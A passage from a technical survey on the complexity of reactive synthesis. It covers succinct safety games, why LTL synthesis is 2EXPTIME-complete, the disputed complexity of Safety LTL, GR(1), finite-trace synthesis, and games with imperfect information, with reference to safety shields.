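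Splitting the game into independent parts can help even more. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) splits the error condition into several conditions and builds a smaller game for each, with only the variables that can affect that condition, directly or through other latches. If no two of these games share a latch or a controllable input, the controller wins the original game exactly when it wins all of them. A hundred latches in ten separate groups of ten then give ten games of 1,024 states each, instead of one game with about 10^30 states.

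If the smaller games share controllable inputs, the controller may win each one and still lose the original game. For example, one condition might forbid opening a valve and another might forbid closing it. Brenguier and colleagues therefore combine the partial solutions and run further computations on the whole game. Their method often saves time in practice, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

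The problem can remain EXPTIME-hard even when each variable interacts with only a few others. In the version of the reduction without a counter, the circuit can store the machine's state in the cell under the head. The next contents of each cell then depend only on that cell, its two neighbours and the players' current choices. If M always returns to the first cell before accepting, the error latch needs to read only that cell. The game is still EXPTIME-hard because the cells form one connected tape.

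Chung proves that some restrictions on the formula games remove the hardness. If the formula is an OR of ANDs, and each AND contains at most two variables or negated variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins, even if each player has such a formula to make true. If each AND can contain up to six, the two-formula game is EXPTIME-complete again.

The difficulty also depends on how many variables a player may change in one turn. In a variant of G6, both players may reset all their own variables on every turn. If the controller has a setting that no environment setting can turn into an accident, it can choose that setting and keep it forever. The environment therefore wins on its first move, on its second or never. Chung places this variant in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes inside PSPACE that each allow only a fixed number of alternations between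 the players.

Some systems have an order on their states in which a higher state is never safer than a lower one. For example, a machine with more broken parts may be at least as dangerous as one with fewer. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) gives an algorithm that uses such an order. Once the algorithm finds a losing state, it can treat every higher state as losing without exploring those states.

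An order of this kind does not remove the hardness by itself. Any succinct safety game can be given such an order by adding, for every latch p, a second latch p′ that always has the opposite value. The rules can then use p′ wherever they used "not p", the same trick that removed the NOT gates in the proof of P-completeness. Turning on more latches in one round can then only turn on more latches, including the error latch, in the next. The new game has about twice as many latches as the old one and the same winner. The order does not help because no two different states that can occur in a play are comparable. If p is on in only one of them, p′ is on only in the other.

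The game does become easier if the rules are also monotone in the inputs, meaning that turning on an input can never turn off a latch in the next round. It is then always optimal for the environment to turn on all its inputs and for the controller to turn off all of its own. An algorithm therefore needs to simulate only this one play, which it can do with polynomial memory.

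## Why does synthesis from LTL take doubly exponential time?

An LTL formula can describe a far larger game than a circuit of the same length. A circuit with v latches has at most 2^v states, whereas a formula of length proportional to n can require the controller to store 2^n bits, which have 2^(2^n) possible values. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in doubly exponential time and that no algorithm is faster on every formula.

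### From a formula to a nondeterministic automaton

The standard algorithm translates the formula into an automaton that reads the run step by step, then makes this automaton deterministic and solves a game on it.

Each state of the initial automaton is a set of subformulas that have to be true of the rest of the run. The rules for moving between states follow from the meaning of the operators:

- If a state contains X f, the next state must contain f.
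- If a state contains f U g, it must either contain g, or contain f and be followed by another state that contains f U g.

Several next states may satisfy these rules, so the automaton is nondeterministic and accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices works. The rules alone would allow f U g to stay in the state forever without g ever becoming true. A Büchi condition prevents this by marking some states as accepting and requiring the sequence to visit accepting states infinitely often. For a single formula f U g, the accepting states are those that contain g or do not contain f U g. If there are several such formulas, the automaton checks them in turn, which multiplies the number of states by at most about n.

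A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, so there are at most 2^n sets of them. The automaton therefore has 2^O(n) states, meaning at most 2^(cn) for some constant c. In *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, Vardi dates this translation to his 1983 work with Pierre Wolper.

### Why the game needs a deterministic automaton

Suppose the environment controls p and the specification is X p ∨ X ¬p. Every run satisfies it, so the controller should always win. But at the first step, the nondeterministic automaton has to choose between a state containing X p and one containing X ¬p. If the controller made this choice, the environment could then set p to the opposite value. If the environment made it, it could deliberately choose the wrong state. Either way, the controller would lose. As Vardi puts it, nondeterministic automata have perfect foresight, which strategies lack.

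For finite words, the subset construction is a simple way to make a nondeterministic automaton deterministic. The deterministic automaton tracks every state the nondeterministic one could be in, so if the nondeterministic automaton has m states, the deterministic one has at most 2^m.

For infinite runs, the sets of possible states do not contain enough information. One example is the requirement that a stream of bits contain only finitely many 0s. A nondeterministic automaton can stay in state a and, on reading any 1, move to the accepting state b, guessing that no more 0s will come. If a 0 does come, that attempt fails. On the stream 1, 1, 1, … the set of possible states is {a, b} after every bit. On the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … it alternates between {a, b} and {a}. The set contains b infinitely often in both cases, but on the alternating stream every attempt that moves to b fails on the next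 bit.

Shmuel Safra solved this problem in 1988 with a construction whose states are trees of such sets. The trees record how long each group of attempts has survived. The construction turns an automaton with m states into one with m^O(m) states. The result can be a parity automaton, in which every state has a number and a run is accepting if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For the bit stream, two states are enough. The automaton goes to a state numbered 1 after each 0 and to a state numbered 2 after each 1.

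With m = 2^O(n), the deterministic automaton has 2^(2^O(n)) states. The last column of the table leaves out the constants:

| Object | Size | Size for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | n | 10 |
| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | 2^O(n) | 1,024 |
| Deterministic parity automaton | 2^(2^O(n)) | 1,024^1,024, a number with 3,083 digits |

The growth can be large even for small automata. Vardi cites a 2005 experiment in which determinizing a Büchi automaton with 9 states produced one with 1,059,057 states.

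### Solving the game

In each round of the game, the controller sets the outputs, the environment sets the inputs, and the deterministic automaton moves to its next state. The controller wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Safety games are the special case in which the error state has number 1 and can never be left, and all other states have number 2.

Solving this parity game does not add a third exponential. Known algorithms solve a parity game with N states and k different numbers in about N^k steps or fewer. Here N is doubly exponential in n, but k is only singly exponential, because Safra's construction needs only O(m) numbers. If N = 2^(2^(cn)) and k = 2^(dn), then

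N^k = 2^(2^(cn) · 2^(dn)) = 2^(2^((c+d)n)),

which is still doubly exponential. This completes the upper bound.

### A family of formulas that needs a huge memory

No translation from LTL to deterministic automata can avoid a doubly exponential blowup in the worst case. Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg proved this with a family of formulas whose length grows linearly in n and whose smallest deterministic automata have at least 2^(2^n) states. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) corrected some errors in the formulas and computed the automata for small n.

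The formulas describe a list of words, each with n letters, followed by a query. For n = 2 a run might be

# ab # ba # $ ba # # # …

The sign $ announces the query, here the word ba. The run satisfies the formula if the query also occurs in the list. Each position i in a word has its own two propositions, aᵢ and bᵢ. The formula

mᵢ = (aᵢ ∧ F($ ∧ F aᵢ)) ∨ (bᵢ ∧ F($ ∧ F bᵢ))

is true at the i-th letter of a listed word if the query has the same letter in position i. The main part of the specification for n = 2 is then

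F(# ∧ X(¬# ∧ ((m₁ ∨ m₂) U #))),

which means that every letter of some listed word matches the query. The remaining parts fix the format. Longer words only need more copies of the same short pieces.

When a deterministic automaton reaches the $ sign, its state must record which words were in the list. Suppose one list contains ab and ba, and another contains only ab. If both lists led to the same state, the automaton would give the same answer to the query ba in both cases, which would be wrong in one of them. With n = 2 there are four possible words and 16 possible sets of words, so the automaton needs at least 16 states. It needs more than 16 because it must also track its position in the current word and compare the query with the list.

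| Letters per word | Possible words | Sets of words | States of the smallest deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 82 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 2,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | program ran out of memory |

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which listed word will match and store only that one, so it needs roughly n · 2^n states. Making the automaton deterministic causes the second exponential blowup.

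A small change turns the example into a synthesis problem. Let the environment choose the letters, and give the controller one output, called yes. The new specification is

format → (match ↔ F($ ∧ X…X yes)), with n + 1 copies of X.

The specification requires the controller to output yes just after the query if and only if the query was in the list. If the environment breaks the format, the controller wins. A controller for this specification always exists, since it only has to remember the list. But it needs at least 2^(2^n) states, for the same reason as the automaton. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion states.

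This family of formulas proves that controllers can be enormous, but not that realizability is hard to decide, because every formula in the family is realizable.

### Writing a computation into the run

The proof that realizability is 2EXPTIME-hard uses alternating Turing machines with exponential memory. Chandra and colleagues proved that these machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. In the reduction to circuits, each tape cell had its own latches. A tape of 2^n cells would need exponentially many latches, so the controller instead writes the tape one cell per step.

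Let M be such a machine, with an input x and 2^n tape cells, where n is polynomial in the length of x. In each step the controller outputs:

- the address of a cell as n bits, c₀ to cₙ₋₁;
- the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the state of M;
- a bit e that stays the same within a configuration and changes from one configuration to the next;
- a bit that selects M's next move in existential states.

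The environment controls two input bits. One selects M's next move in universal states, and the other, obj, lets the environment object to the cell the controller has just written.

The specification requires the controller to begin with M's initial configuration and eventually to write an accepting state. It also requires the addresses to count upwards from 0 and to start again at 0 after the last cell. A short formula can express the counting, because adding 1 to a binary number flips a bit exactly when all the lower bits are 1:

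G((cᵢ ↔ X ¬cᵢ) ↔ (c₀ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁)) for each i.

The requirement that is difficult to express is that each configuration follows from the previous one. A cell's new content depends on its old content and that of its two neighbours, so the formula has to compare cells with the same address in successive configurations. These cells are 2^n steps apart, so getting from one to the other with X would take 2^n copies of the operator. The operator F can reach any distance, but LTL cannot store the current address for use at a later step. If the formula used a separate condition "F cᵢ" for each address bit, a different later cell could satisfy each condition.

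The environment's objection solves this problem by singling out one later cell. At any earlier step, the formula

¬obj U (obj ∧ cᵢ)

is true if bit i of the address is 1 at the next objection. The current cell therefore has the same address as the cell under objection if

same = (c₀ ↔ (¬obj U (obj ∧ c₀))) ∧ … ∧ (cₙ₋₁ ↔ (¬obj U (obj ∧ cₙ₋₁))).

All n comparisons now refer to the same later cell. With n = 3, the formula compares cell 5 with cell 5 of a later configuration by checking that the bits 1, 0 and 1 agree. With n = 100, the two cells are 2^100 steps apart, but the formula has only a hundred short parts.

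The bit e ensures that the comparison concerns the next configuration and not a later one. If e is on at the current cell, the extra condition is

next = (e ∧ ¬obj) U ((¬e ∧ ¬obj) U (¬e ∧ obj)),

and if e is off, the roles of e and ¬e are reversed. The specification can now require, for every step of the run, that if "same" and "next" are true, the symbol under objection is the one that M's rules produce from the current cell and its neighbours. The number of combinations of three neighbouring symbols depends only on M, not on n.

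### Why the reduction works

If M accepts x, the controller can write M's true configurations and select existential moves that lead to acceptance whichever moves the environment selects. Every objection then fails, and the controller eventually writes an accepting state.

If M does not accept x, the environment can select universal moves that prevent acceptance. A controller that writes only true configurations then never reaches an accepting state. If the controller writes any false symbols, the environment objects to the first one. The previous configuration is still correct, so the comparison reveals the error and the controller loses. The controller must write each symbol before it learns whether the environment will object, so it cannot prepare for the check.

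The environment thus makes M's universal choices and checks the controller's output. The formula's length is polynomial in the length of x, so every problem in 2EXPTIME reduces to LTL realizability. The lower bound is unconditional because it depends only on this reduction and the time hierarchy theorem.

Moshe Vardi and Larry Stockmeyer introduced the underlying technique in 1985 to prove that satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-hard for CTL*, a logic that describes trees of possible runs. *CTL+ is Complete for Double Exponential Time*, by Johannsen and Lange, gives explicit formulas in the same style. In their trees, a marked copy of each cell branches off from the main computation, and the formula compares addresses with the first marked copy on a branch. A controller's strategy is also a tree, with one branch for every sequence of inputs, and an objection serves as the mark. Pnueli's *Synthesis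 of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) credits the doubly exponential bound for synthesis to his co-author Roni Rosner, whose thesis, *Modular Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, appeared in 1992.

The operators X and U make this proof easier, but the result does not depend on them. Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan proved in *Playing Games with Boxes and Diamonds* that games on a given graph remain 2EXPTIME-hard if the formula uses only G and F. Without X and U, a formula can check that certain symbols occur in a certain order, but it cannot exclude gaps between them. Alur et al. therefore write each symbol between two addresses. For cell 5 of a 16-cell tape, the bits of 5 come before the symbol, and the bits of 15 − 5 = 10 come after it in reverse order. The bits of 5 cannot all occur in the right order before the address of cell 5 is complete, and the reversed bits of 10 cannot all occur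 in the right order after cell 5 ends. Any symbol between the two sequences is therefore the symbol in cell 5, even if the formula allows gaps.

### Can another kind of automaton avoid the cost?

Safra's construction is difficult to program, so researchers have looked for alternatives. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) describes a translation that avoids it, but the resulting automata can still be doubly exponential in size.

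*How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) proves that translating LTL into good-for-games automata also takes doubly exponential size in the worst case. These automata are nondeterministic, but their choices can always be made correctly without knowing the future input, so they can be used directly in a game. They can be exponentially smaller than deterministic automata for some requirements, but the proof uses a requirement for which nondeterminism gives them no advantage. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) proves a similar bound for chains of automata that together represent one requirement. Some formulas of length O(n) need chains with at least 2^(2^n) states in total.

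These results concern particular representations. Rosner's bound on the running time also covers algorithms that use no automata at all.

### Why satisfiability and model checking are easier

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether every run of a given system satisfies a formula. Model checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete, even though their standard algorithms start with the same translation into a Büchi automaton.

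| Problem | Question | Automaton | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Does some run satisfy the formula? | Nondeterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| Model checking | Does every run of this system satisfy it? | Nondeterministic, for the negated formula | PSPACE-complete |
| Synthesis | Does some controller make every run satisfy it? | Deterministic | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Satisfiability has no opponent, so the algorithm can choose the run and the automaton's guesses together. It looks for a path to an accepting state that lies on a cycle. A state is a set of subformulas and takes about n bits to store, so Savitch's method can search for the path in polynomial memory without writing out the automaton.

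Model checking reduces to a similar search. A run that violates the formula satisfies its negation, so the algorithm builds an automaton for the negated formula and looks for a run that both the system and the automaton allow. Negation does not help in the same way with synthesis, because if no controller exists, the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller, and finding that strategy means solving another game.

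The hardness proofs for LTL satisfiability and synthesis differ in the length of the tape. For satisfiability, the formula describes a machine with only polynomially many tape cells, say s. Each cell's counterpart in the next configuration is then s steps later, so s nested X operators are enough to compare the two, and the proof doesn't need an environment to point out errors.

Since PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, the time hierarchy theorem makes synthesis provably harder than the other two problems.

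### The dispute over what the bound means

Rosner's result gave synthesis a bad reputation, which led to a long lull in research before 2005. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues report in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011) that practitioners came to regard synthesis as "hopelessly intractable". They responded by restricting the specifications so that the user supplies deterministic automata and the algorithm avoids both exponential steps of the translation.

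Vardi objects to the pessimistic reading of the bound. He points out that it covers only the worst case, and programs routinely solve large instances of other problems with similarly discouraging bounds, such as NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems. He also argues that the smallest controller may be doubly exponential in size, so designing it by hand would be no better.

The family of list-and-query formulas shows that the claim about the size of controllers is correct. 2EXPTIME-hardness alone does not prove it, although Vardi's slides suggest that it does. If every realizable formula had a controller with only exponentially many states, an algorithm could guess the controller and verify it in exponential time by model checking, so realizability would be in NEXP. NEXP would then equal 2EXPTIME, which the hierarchy theorem does not exclude.

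What follows for design by hand is less clear, because the number of states is a poor measure of a designer's work. In the list-and-query example, a programmer can write a few lines of code that keep one bit for each possible word. For n = 30 this takes 2^30 bits, or 134 megabytes, although the controller has so many states that their number has about 323 million digits. (Whether short programs always exist is a separate question. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* proves that if every realizable formula had a controller program of at most exponential size, EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, would equal 2EXPTIME.)

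Designing controllers by hand does not avoid the lower bound. In the reduction from Turing machines, suppose M is deterministic. A programmer could easily write a controller that simulates M and outputs its configurations, but this controller meets the specification only if M accepts, and the programmer would still have to find out whether it does. Any general procedure for producing controllers that are known to be correct also decides realizability, so the lower bound applies whether people or computers carry it out.

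Limiting the size of the controller makes the problem easier, which supports Vardi's view that part of the difficulty comes from the controllers themselves. An algorithm can go through all controllers with at most k states, one at a time, and model-check each of them. If k is at most polynomial in the length of the formula, this takes only polynomial memory, compared with doubly exponential time for the unrestricted problem. In *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues proved that the bounded problem is NP-complete when the specification is a deterministic Büchi automaton and k is written in unary. If the search fails, a larger controller might still satisfy the specification. To rule that out, the algorithm would have to try controllers of up to doubly exponential size.

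Experiments give some support to the argument that the bound is only a worst case. In *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, Filiot, Jin and Raskin turn LTL synthesis into safety games by limiting how often a run may visit certain states. In theory the limit may have to be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but a limit below 3 was enough in all their experiments, and their program could handle some formulas several pages long. In *Reactive Synthesis*, Khalimov (2018) notes that a tool based on Safra's construction performed very well in the 2017 synthesis competition, although many researchers had thought the construction impractical. He thinks engineers rarely use synthesis mainly because complete specifications are difficult to write.

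But these successes depend on which formulas people test. Benchmarks often describe devices, such as arbiters, for which engineers already know that a small controller exists. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, 2021) still describes synthesis as impractical for systems beyond a certain size and complexity, despite progress in algorithms and tools. Some hard specifications also look realistic. The list-and-query formulas, for example, could describe a device that records serial numbers and later answers whether it has seen a particular one. This task is easy to program, but an algorithm that writes out every state of the controller will fail on it for quite small n.

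## Are the safety specifications that shields use any easier?

The 2EXPTIME bound applies to full LTL. Shields normally enforce only safety properties, which designers often specify with an automaton or by marking some states of the model as unsafe. How much easier the restriction to safety makes the problem depends mainly on the form of the specification.

If the designer marks unsafe states, there is no formula to translate, and the only computation is solving the game. If the designer instead supplies a deterministic automaton with k states and the model has N states, their product has at most kN states, and the attractor algorithm solves the game on it in linear time. This avoids both exponential blowups of the LTL translation, because the designer has already supplied the automaton that the translation would produce. A nondeterministic automaton must first be determinized by the subset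 construction, which reintroduces one of the blowups.

Two sources of exponential growth remain. A model described by v Boolean variables can have 2^v states. If the specification consists of several automata, their sizes multiply, so ten rules with four states each can produce about a million combinations. No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, because each tape cell in the reduction to succinct games could have its own small automaton.

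De Giacomo and Rubin (2018) show in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* that a related planning problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the model's description and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal formula. They remark that models are typically large and goals small. For a shield with a few short rules, the number of variables in the model may therefore matter more than the doubly exponential growth in the size of the rules.

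### Safety formulas still need large automata

Some designers start from formulas. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), for example, studies shields for safety formulas whose propositions can be conditions on numbers, so a state may have infinitely many successors.

A finite run is a bad prefix of a formula if every continuation of it violates the formula. The automaton for a safety property only has to recognise bad prefixes. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2022) note in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that the subset construction is enough for this, without Safra's construction. For a formula of length 10, leaving out constants as before, the bound on the number of states falls from 1,024^1,024 to 2^1,024. The bound is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

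Some safety formulas need automata of this size. Negating the list-and-query requirement gives the safety property that the query never matches a listed word. Its bad prefixes are the runs in which a match has already occurred, so a deterministic automaton that recognises them needs at least 2^(2^n) states.

This formula belongs to Safety LTL, the part of LTL that allows negation only in front of single propositions and whose only temporal operators are X, G and R ("release"). The formula p R q means that q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never holds. Safety LTL can express every safety property that LTL can.

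### The disputed complexity of Safety LTL

As with full LTL, large automata do not by themselves prove that realizability is hard to decide. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, claimed that the problem is only EXPTIME-complete, against an earlier conjecture of 2EXPTIME-completeness. They argued that a polynomial-time procedure can rewrite every Safety LTL formula in the form

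α ∧ Gψ,

where α restricts the controller's first outputs and X is the only temporal operator in ψ. The new formula has a controller exactly when the old one does, but it may use extra variables and need not describe the same runs. The existence of doubly exponential automata for bad prefixes therefore does not refute the claim by itself.

The obvious way to eliminate R shows why such a rewriting is difficult. It gives the controller a new output r that stands for p R q, with the rule

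G(r → (q ∧ (p ∨ X r))).

If the controller turns r on, p R q must hold. The controller can set r correctly if it has access to the future inputs. Otherwise, it may have to turn r on before the inputs determine whether p R q holds. The environment can then choose inputs that make p R q false, just as it could defeat the nondeterministic automaton for X p ∨ X ¬p.

Arteche and Hermo acknowledged a flaw in their proof. In *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL* (2024), they show that a modified version works for a different problem, strong satisfiability, which only requires that every infinite input sequence have a suitable output sequence. The outputs may therefore depend on future inputs.

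Artale and colleagues claimed the opposite, that realizability for Safety LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. Their proof starts from realizability for LTL on finite traces, which is 2EXPTIME-complete. They add an output e that marks the end of the trace, which lets them turn a formula about a finite trace into one about the beginning of an infinite run, without using G or R. They then negate this formula and exchange the players' roles to get an instance of Safety LTL realizability.

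According to Arteche and Hermo's 2024 paper, the published proofs of both claims are incorrect, which leaves a gap between EXPTIME-hardness and the 2EXPTIME upper bound. Artale and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025 and kept their claim.

One step in their original proof is indeed wrong. The translation of p R q contains four copies of the translation of q, so nesting ten releases in the position of q produces about a million copies, whereas the paper describes the growth as linear. But the step looks repairable. The formulas that encode a Turing machine nest temporal operators other than X only to a fixed depth, and X causes no copying, so their length grows by at most a constant factor. With this change the argument appears to work, which would make Safety LTL as hard as full LTL.

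### Safety rules that cost only one exponential

Designers can avoid the second exponential by restricting the form of their rules. Arteche and Hermo (2024) proved that realizability for formulas of the form α ∧ Gψ is EXPTIME-complete. If ψ has k variables and refers to at most d steps ahead, an automaton only has to store the last d steps, which takes about kd bits. The rule for the water tank's valve has one variable and refers to three steps ahead, so it needs three bits, plus a little extra to handle the start of the run.

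The problem is also EXPTIME-hard, because every succinct safety game can be written as a formula of this form. The circuit's latches and gates become outputs of the controller. The condition α sets all latches to 0, while ψ fixes the value of each gate, gives the next value of each latch and forbids the error latch from turning on.

The restriction to a single G in front of the formula matters. Artale and colleagues assume that every formula built from G and X has a singly exponential automaton, but the list-and-query requirement is a counterexample. For n = 2 its main part can take the form

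F(# ∧ X(m₁ ∧ X(m₂ ∧ X #))),

and the negation of this formula contains only G and X.

Another option is to write rules about the past. The operator Y p means that p held at the previous step, and p S q ("since") means that q held at some step up to now and p has held at every step after it. If ψ contains only past operators, an automaton for Gψ needs one bit per subformula. For example, the bit for p S q is 1 if q holds now, or if p holds now and the bit was 1 at the previous step. The automaton is deterministic because these bits don't depend on the future.

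Artale and colleagues point out that rules of this form can express every safety property that LTL can express, and that realizability for these rules is EXPTIME-complete. Safety LTL can still have higher complexity because the same property may need a much longer formula when written as a rule of this form. A past formula of length m has an automaton with at most about 2^m states, and the list-and-query property needs at least 2^(2^n) states, so a past formula for this property must have length roughly 2^n or more.

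*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes PPLTL+, a past-based logic that can express every LTL property, including non-safety properties. Synthesis from PPLTL+ takes exponential time. Translating between LTL and PPLTL+ can require an exponentially longer formula in either direction.

More restrictive forms are even easier in theory. If X is the only temporal operator in the whole specification, the game effectively ends after a fixed number of rounds, and Arteche and Hermo prove that realizability is PSPACE-complete. They also report that there is a PSPACE algorithm for GXW, a fragment that allows G, X and a weak form of "until" only in certain patterns taken from industrial control.

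### GR(1)

A class of specifications called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", goes beyond safety but still needs only exponential time. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced it in 2006, and it is the restricted class that Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues use in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. Its formulas have the form

(init_e ∧ G step_e ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (init_s ∧ G step_s ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

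The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side the controller's obligations. The "init" formulas restrict the first step, and the "step" formulas relate the variables at one step to those at the next. GF means "infinitely often". For a delivery robot, step_s might forbid driving into a closed door, a₁ might be "the door is open", and g₁ and g₂ might be "the robot is in room 1" and "the robot is in room 2". The robot then has to keep visiting both rooms if the door keeps opening.

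In the game, the first player to break an "init" or "step" rule loses immediately. Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the controller can force the next state into the set S. The notation νX stands for the largest set X that satisfies the equation after it, and μY for the smallest such set Y. The winning region is

νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. ( (gⱼ ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬aᵢ ∩ Pre(X)) ).

The three parts inside the brackets are the ways in which the controller can succeed while it pursues goal gⱼ:

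- The goal holds now, and the controller can stay in Z, from where it can pursue the next goal.
- The controller can move to a state in Y, which is closer to the goal.
- The assumption aᵢ is false now, and the controller can stay in X. If the play remains there forever without progress, aᵢ is never true again, so the environment has broken its assumption and the controller wins.

Without goals or assumptions of the GF type, only νZ. Pre(Z) remains, which is the winning region of a safety game. The attractor algorithm computes the same region by collecting the losing states and taking the complement.

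An algorithm computes a largest set by starting with all states and removing some until nothing changes, and a smallest set by starting with none and adding some. With N states, each of the three sets can change at most N times before it settles. Because the computations are nested, a direct implementation computes Pre up to about N³ times for each goal-assumption pair.

Reusing earlier results saves a factor of N. When Z shrinks, the algorithm recomputes Y and X, but X at each stage is never larger than it was at the same stage before, so the algorithm can start from the old X. Over the whole run, the set X at any one stage loses states at most N times. With at most N stages, this leaves about m · n · N² computations of Pre.

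Each computation of Pre counts as one symbolic step, because a symbolic algorithm handles a whole set of states at once. Measured this way, the effort is quadratic in the number of states, N, but exponential in the number of variables. With 30 variables, N is about a billion and N² is about 10^18. Rüdiger Ehlers proved that GR(1) realizability is EXPTIME-complete, as Arteche and Hermo recount, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. The safety part alone makes the problem EXPTIME-hard, because the "step" formulas can describe the circuit of any succinct safety game.

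GR(1) avoids the second exponential by limiting each formula to the current step and the next. If a rule depends on a longer history, the user has to add variables that store the state of a deterministic automaton. For a requirement like list-and-query, this would take exponentially many variables.

### Fewer temporal operators

In 2004, Rajeev Alur and Salvatore La Torre classified the complexity of games on a given graph for several fragments of LTL. The simplest fragment contains Boolean combinations of formulas built only from F ("eventually") and "and". These formulas can need exponentially large deterministic automata, but any path through such an automaton that repeats no state has linear length, because an "eventually" requirement stays satisfied once it has been met. A recursive search can use these short paths to solve the games in polynomial space, and the games are PSPACE-complete.

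If the formulas may also contain X, these paths can be exponentially long, and the games become EXPTIME-complete. If they may contain "or" as well, the automata can be doubly exponential, as the list-and-query formula above shows, but the games can still be solved with exponential memory. Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan showed that allowing G and F to nest freely brings the complexity back to 2EXPTIME, so the complexity depends as much on how a formula combines its operators as on which operators it contains.

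### Do finite runs make synthesis easier?

LTL on finite traces (LTLf) applies the operators of LTL to runs that end. It suits tasks with a natural end, such as plans and business processes. The controller decides when to stop, and the run up to that point must satisfy the formula.

*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) showed that this problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. Its algorithm follows the same steps as the one for infinite runs, but it uses the subset construction instead of Safra's, and in the final game the controller only has to reach an accepting state. The lower-bound proof uses alternating Turing machines with exponential memory, as in the proof for infinite runs.

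Finite traces simplify the automata. For example, on a finite trace, GF a only means that a holds at the last step. *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) translates every LTLf formula into an LTL formula that combines safety properties and negations of safety properties. Spot, an automata library, has a specialised method for making the automata of such formulas deterministic.

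In 2016 Jorge Baier, Alberto Camacho, Christian Muise and Sheila McIlraith circulated a note claiming that LTLf synthesis is only EXPTIME-complete. This contradicts De Giacomo and Vardi's result for the same problem. The four seem to have abandoned the claim, since their *Finite LTL Synthesis as Planning* (2018) describes the problem as 2EXPTIME-complete and credits De Giacomo and Vardi. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) still relies on that bound to prove that synthesis from several LTLf formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete.

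The method of Camacho and colleagues also shows where the two exponentials come from. They turn the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have exponentially many states, and then turn the automaton into a planning problem with one variable per state. Planning of this kind is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the problem's description.

Interpreting safety formulas over finite traces reduces the complexity much further, and Artale and colleagues place the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But if a finite trace satisfies a Safety LTL formula, its first step alone does too, so the controller can make one good move and stop. This makes the result useless for shields, which have to keep the system safe for as long as it runs.

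The table gives the complexity of deciding realizability. In the first row it is measured in the size of the product of the model and the automaton, and in the other rows in the length of the specification, including any description of the model.

| Specification | Complexity | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states or one deterministic automaton, with an explicit graph | Linear time, P-complete | Shields for small models |
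| Circuit with an error latch | EXPTIME-complete | Hardware controllers |
| X only | PSPACE-complete | Tasks with a fixed number of steps |
| GXW | In PSPACE | Industrial control |
| α ∧ Gψ, with only X in ψ | EXPTIME-complete | Timing rules, such as the one for the valve |
| Gψ, with only past operators in ψ | EXPTIME-complete | Rules that depend on history |
| GR(1) | EXPTIME-complete | Arbiters, robots with recurring goals |
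| Safety LTL | EXPTIME-hard, in 2EXPTIME, probably 2EXPTIME-complete | General safety rules |
| LTL on finite traces | 2EXPTIME-complete | Plans, business processes |
| Full LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | General reactive systems |

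## What do hidden information and several controllers add?

The bounds so far apply to a single controller that always knows the exact state of the game. Real controllers rely on sensors, which may be imprecise or have an obstructed view. In the standard model, every state has an observation, such as a rounded sensor reading, and several states can share the same one. The controller knows the game graph but sees only the observation of the current state, so it has to choose the same action after any two histories that produce the same sequence of observations.

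### A game that the controller loses if it cannot see the state

Suppose a robot repeatedly comes to a pair of doors. One door leads on and the other opens onto a stairwell. The game has four states:

- Start: whatever the robot does, the environment moves the play to L or R.
- L: the left door leads back to Start, and the right door leads to Fall.
- R: the right door leads back to Start, and the left door leads to Fall.
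- Fall: the unsafe state.

A robot that can tell L from R always picks the correct door and wins. If L and R look the same, the robot loses, because either door may be the wrong one.

In *Games with Imperfect Information*, Doyen and Raskin describe a similar game in which the controller has to reach a goal and a wrong guess only sends it back to the start. The controller can choose at random and will eventually reach the goal with probability 1. Random choices do not help the robot, because its first wrong guess causes an accident.

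But memory can help. Suppose the game has two starting states that look different, and one always leads to L while the other always leads to R. The robot can win by remembering which one it saw. If the robot can see the full state throughout a safety game, it never needs to remember anything beyond the current state.

### Tracking the set of possible states

As in the subset construction for automata, the controller can keep track of K, the set of states the game could be in. After it takes action a and sees observation o, the new set is

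K′ = { t : t has observation o, and a can lead from some state in K to t }.

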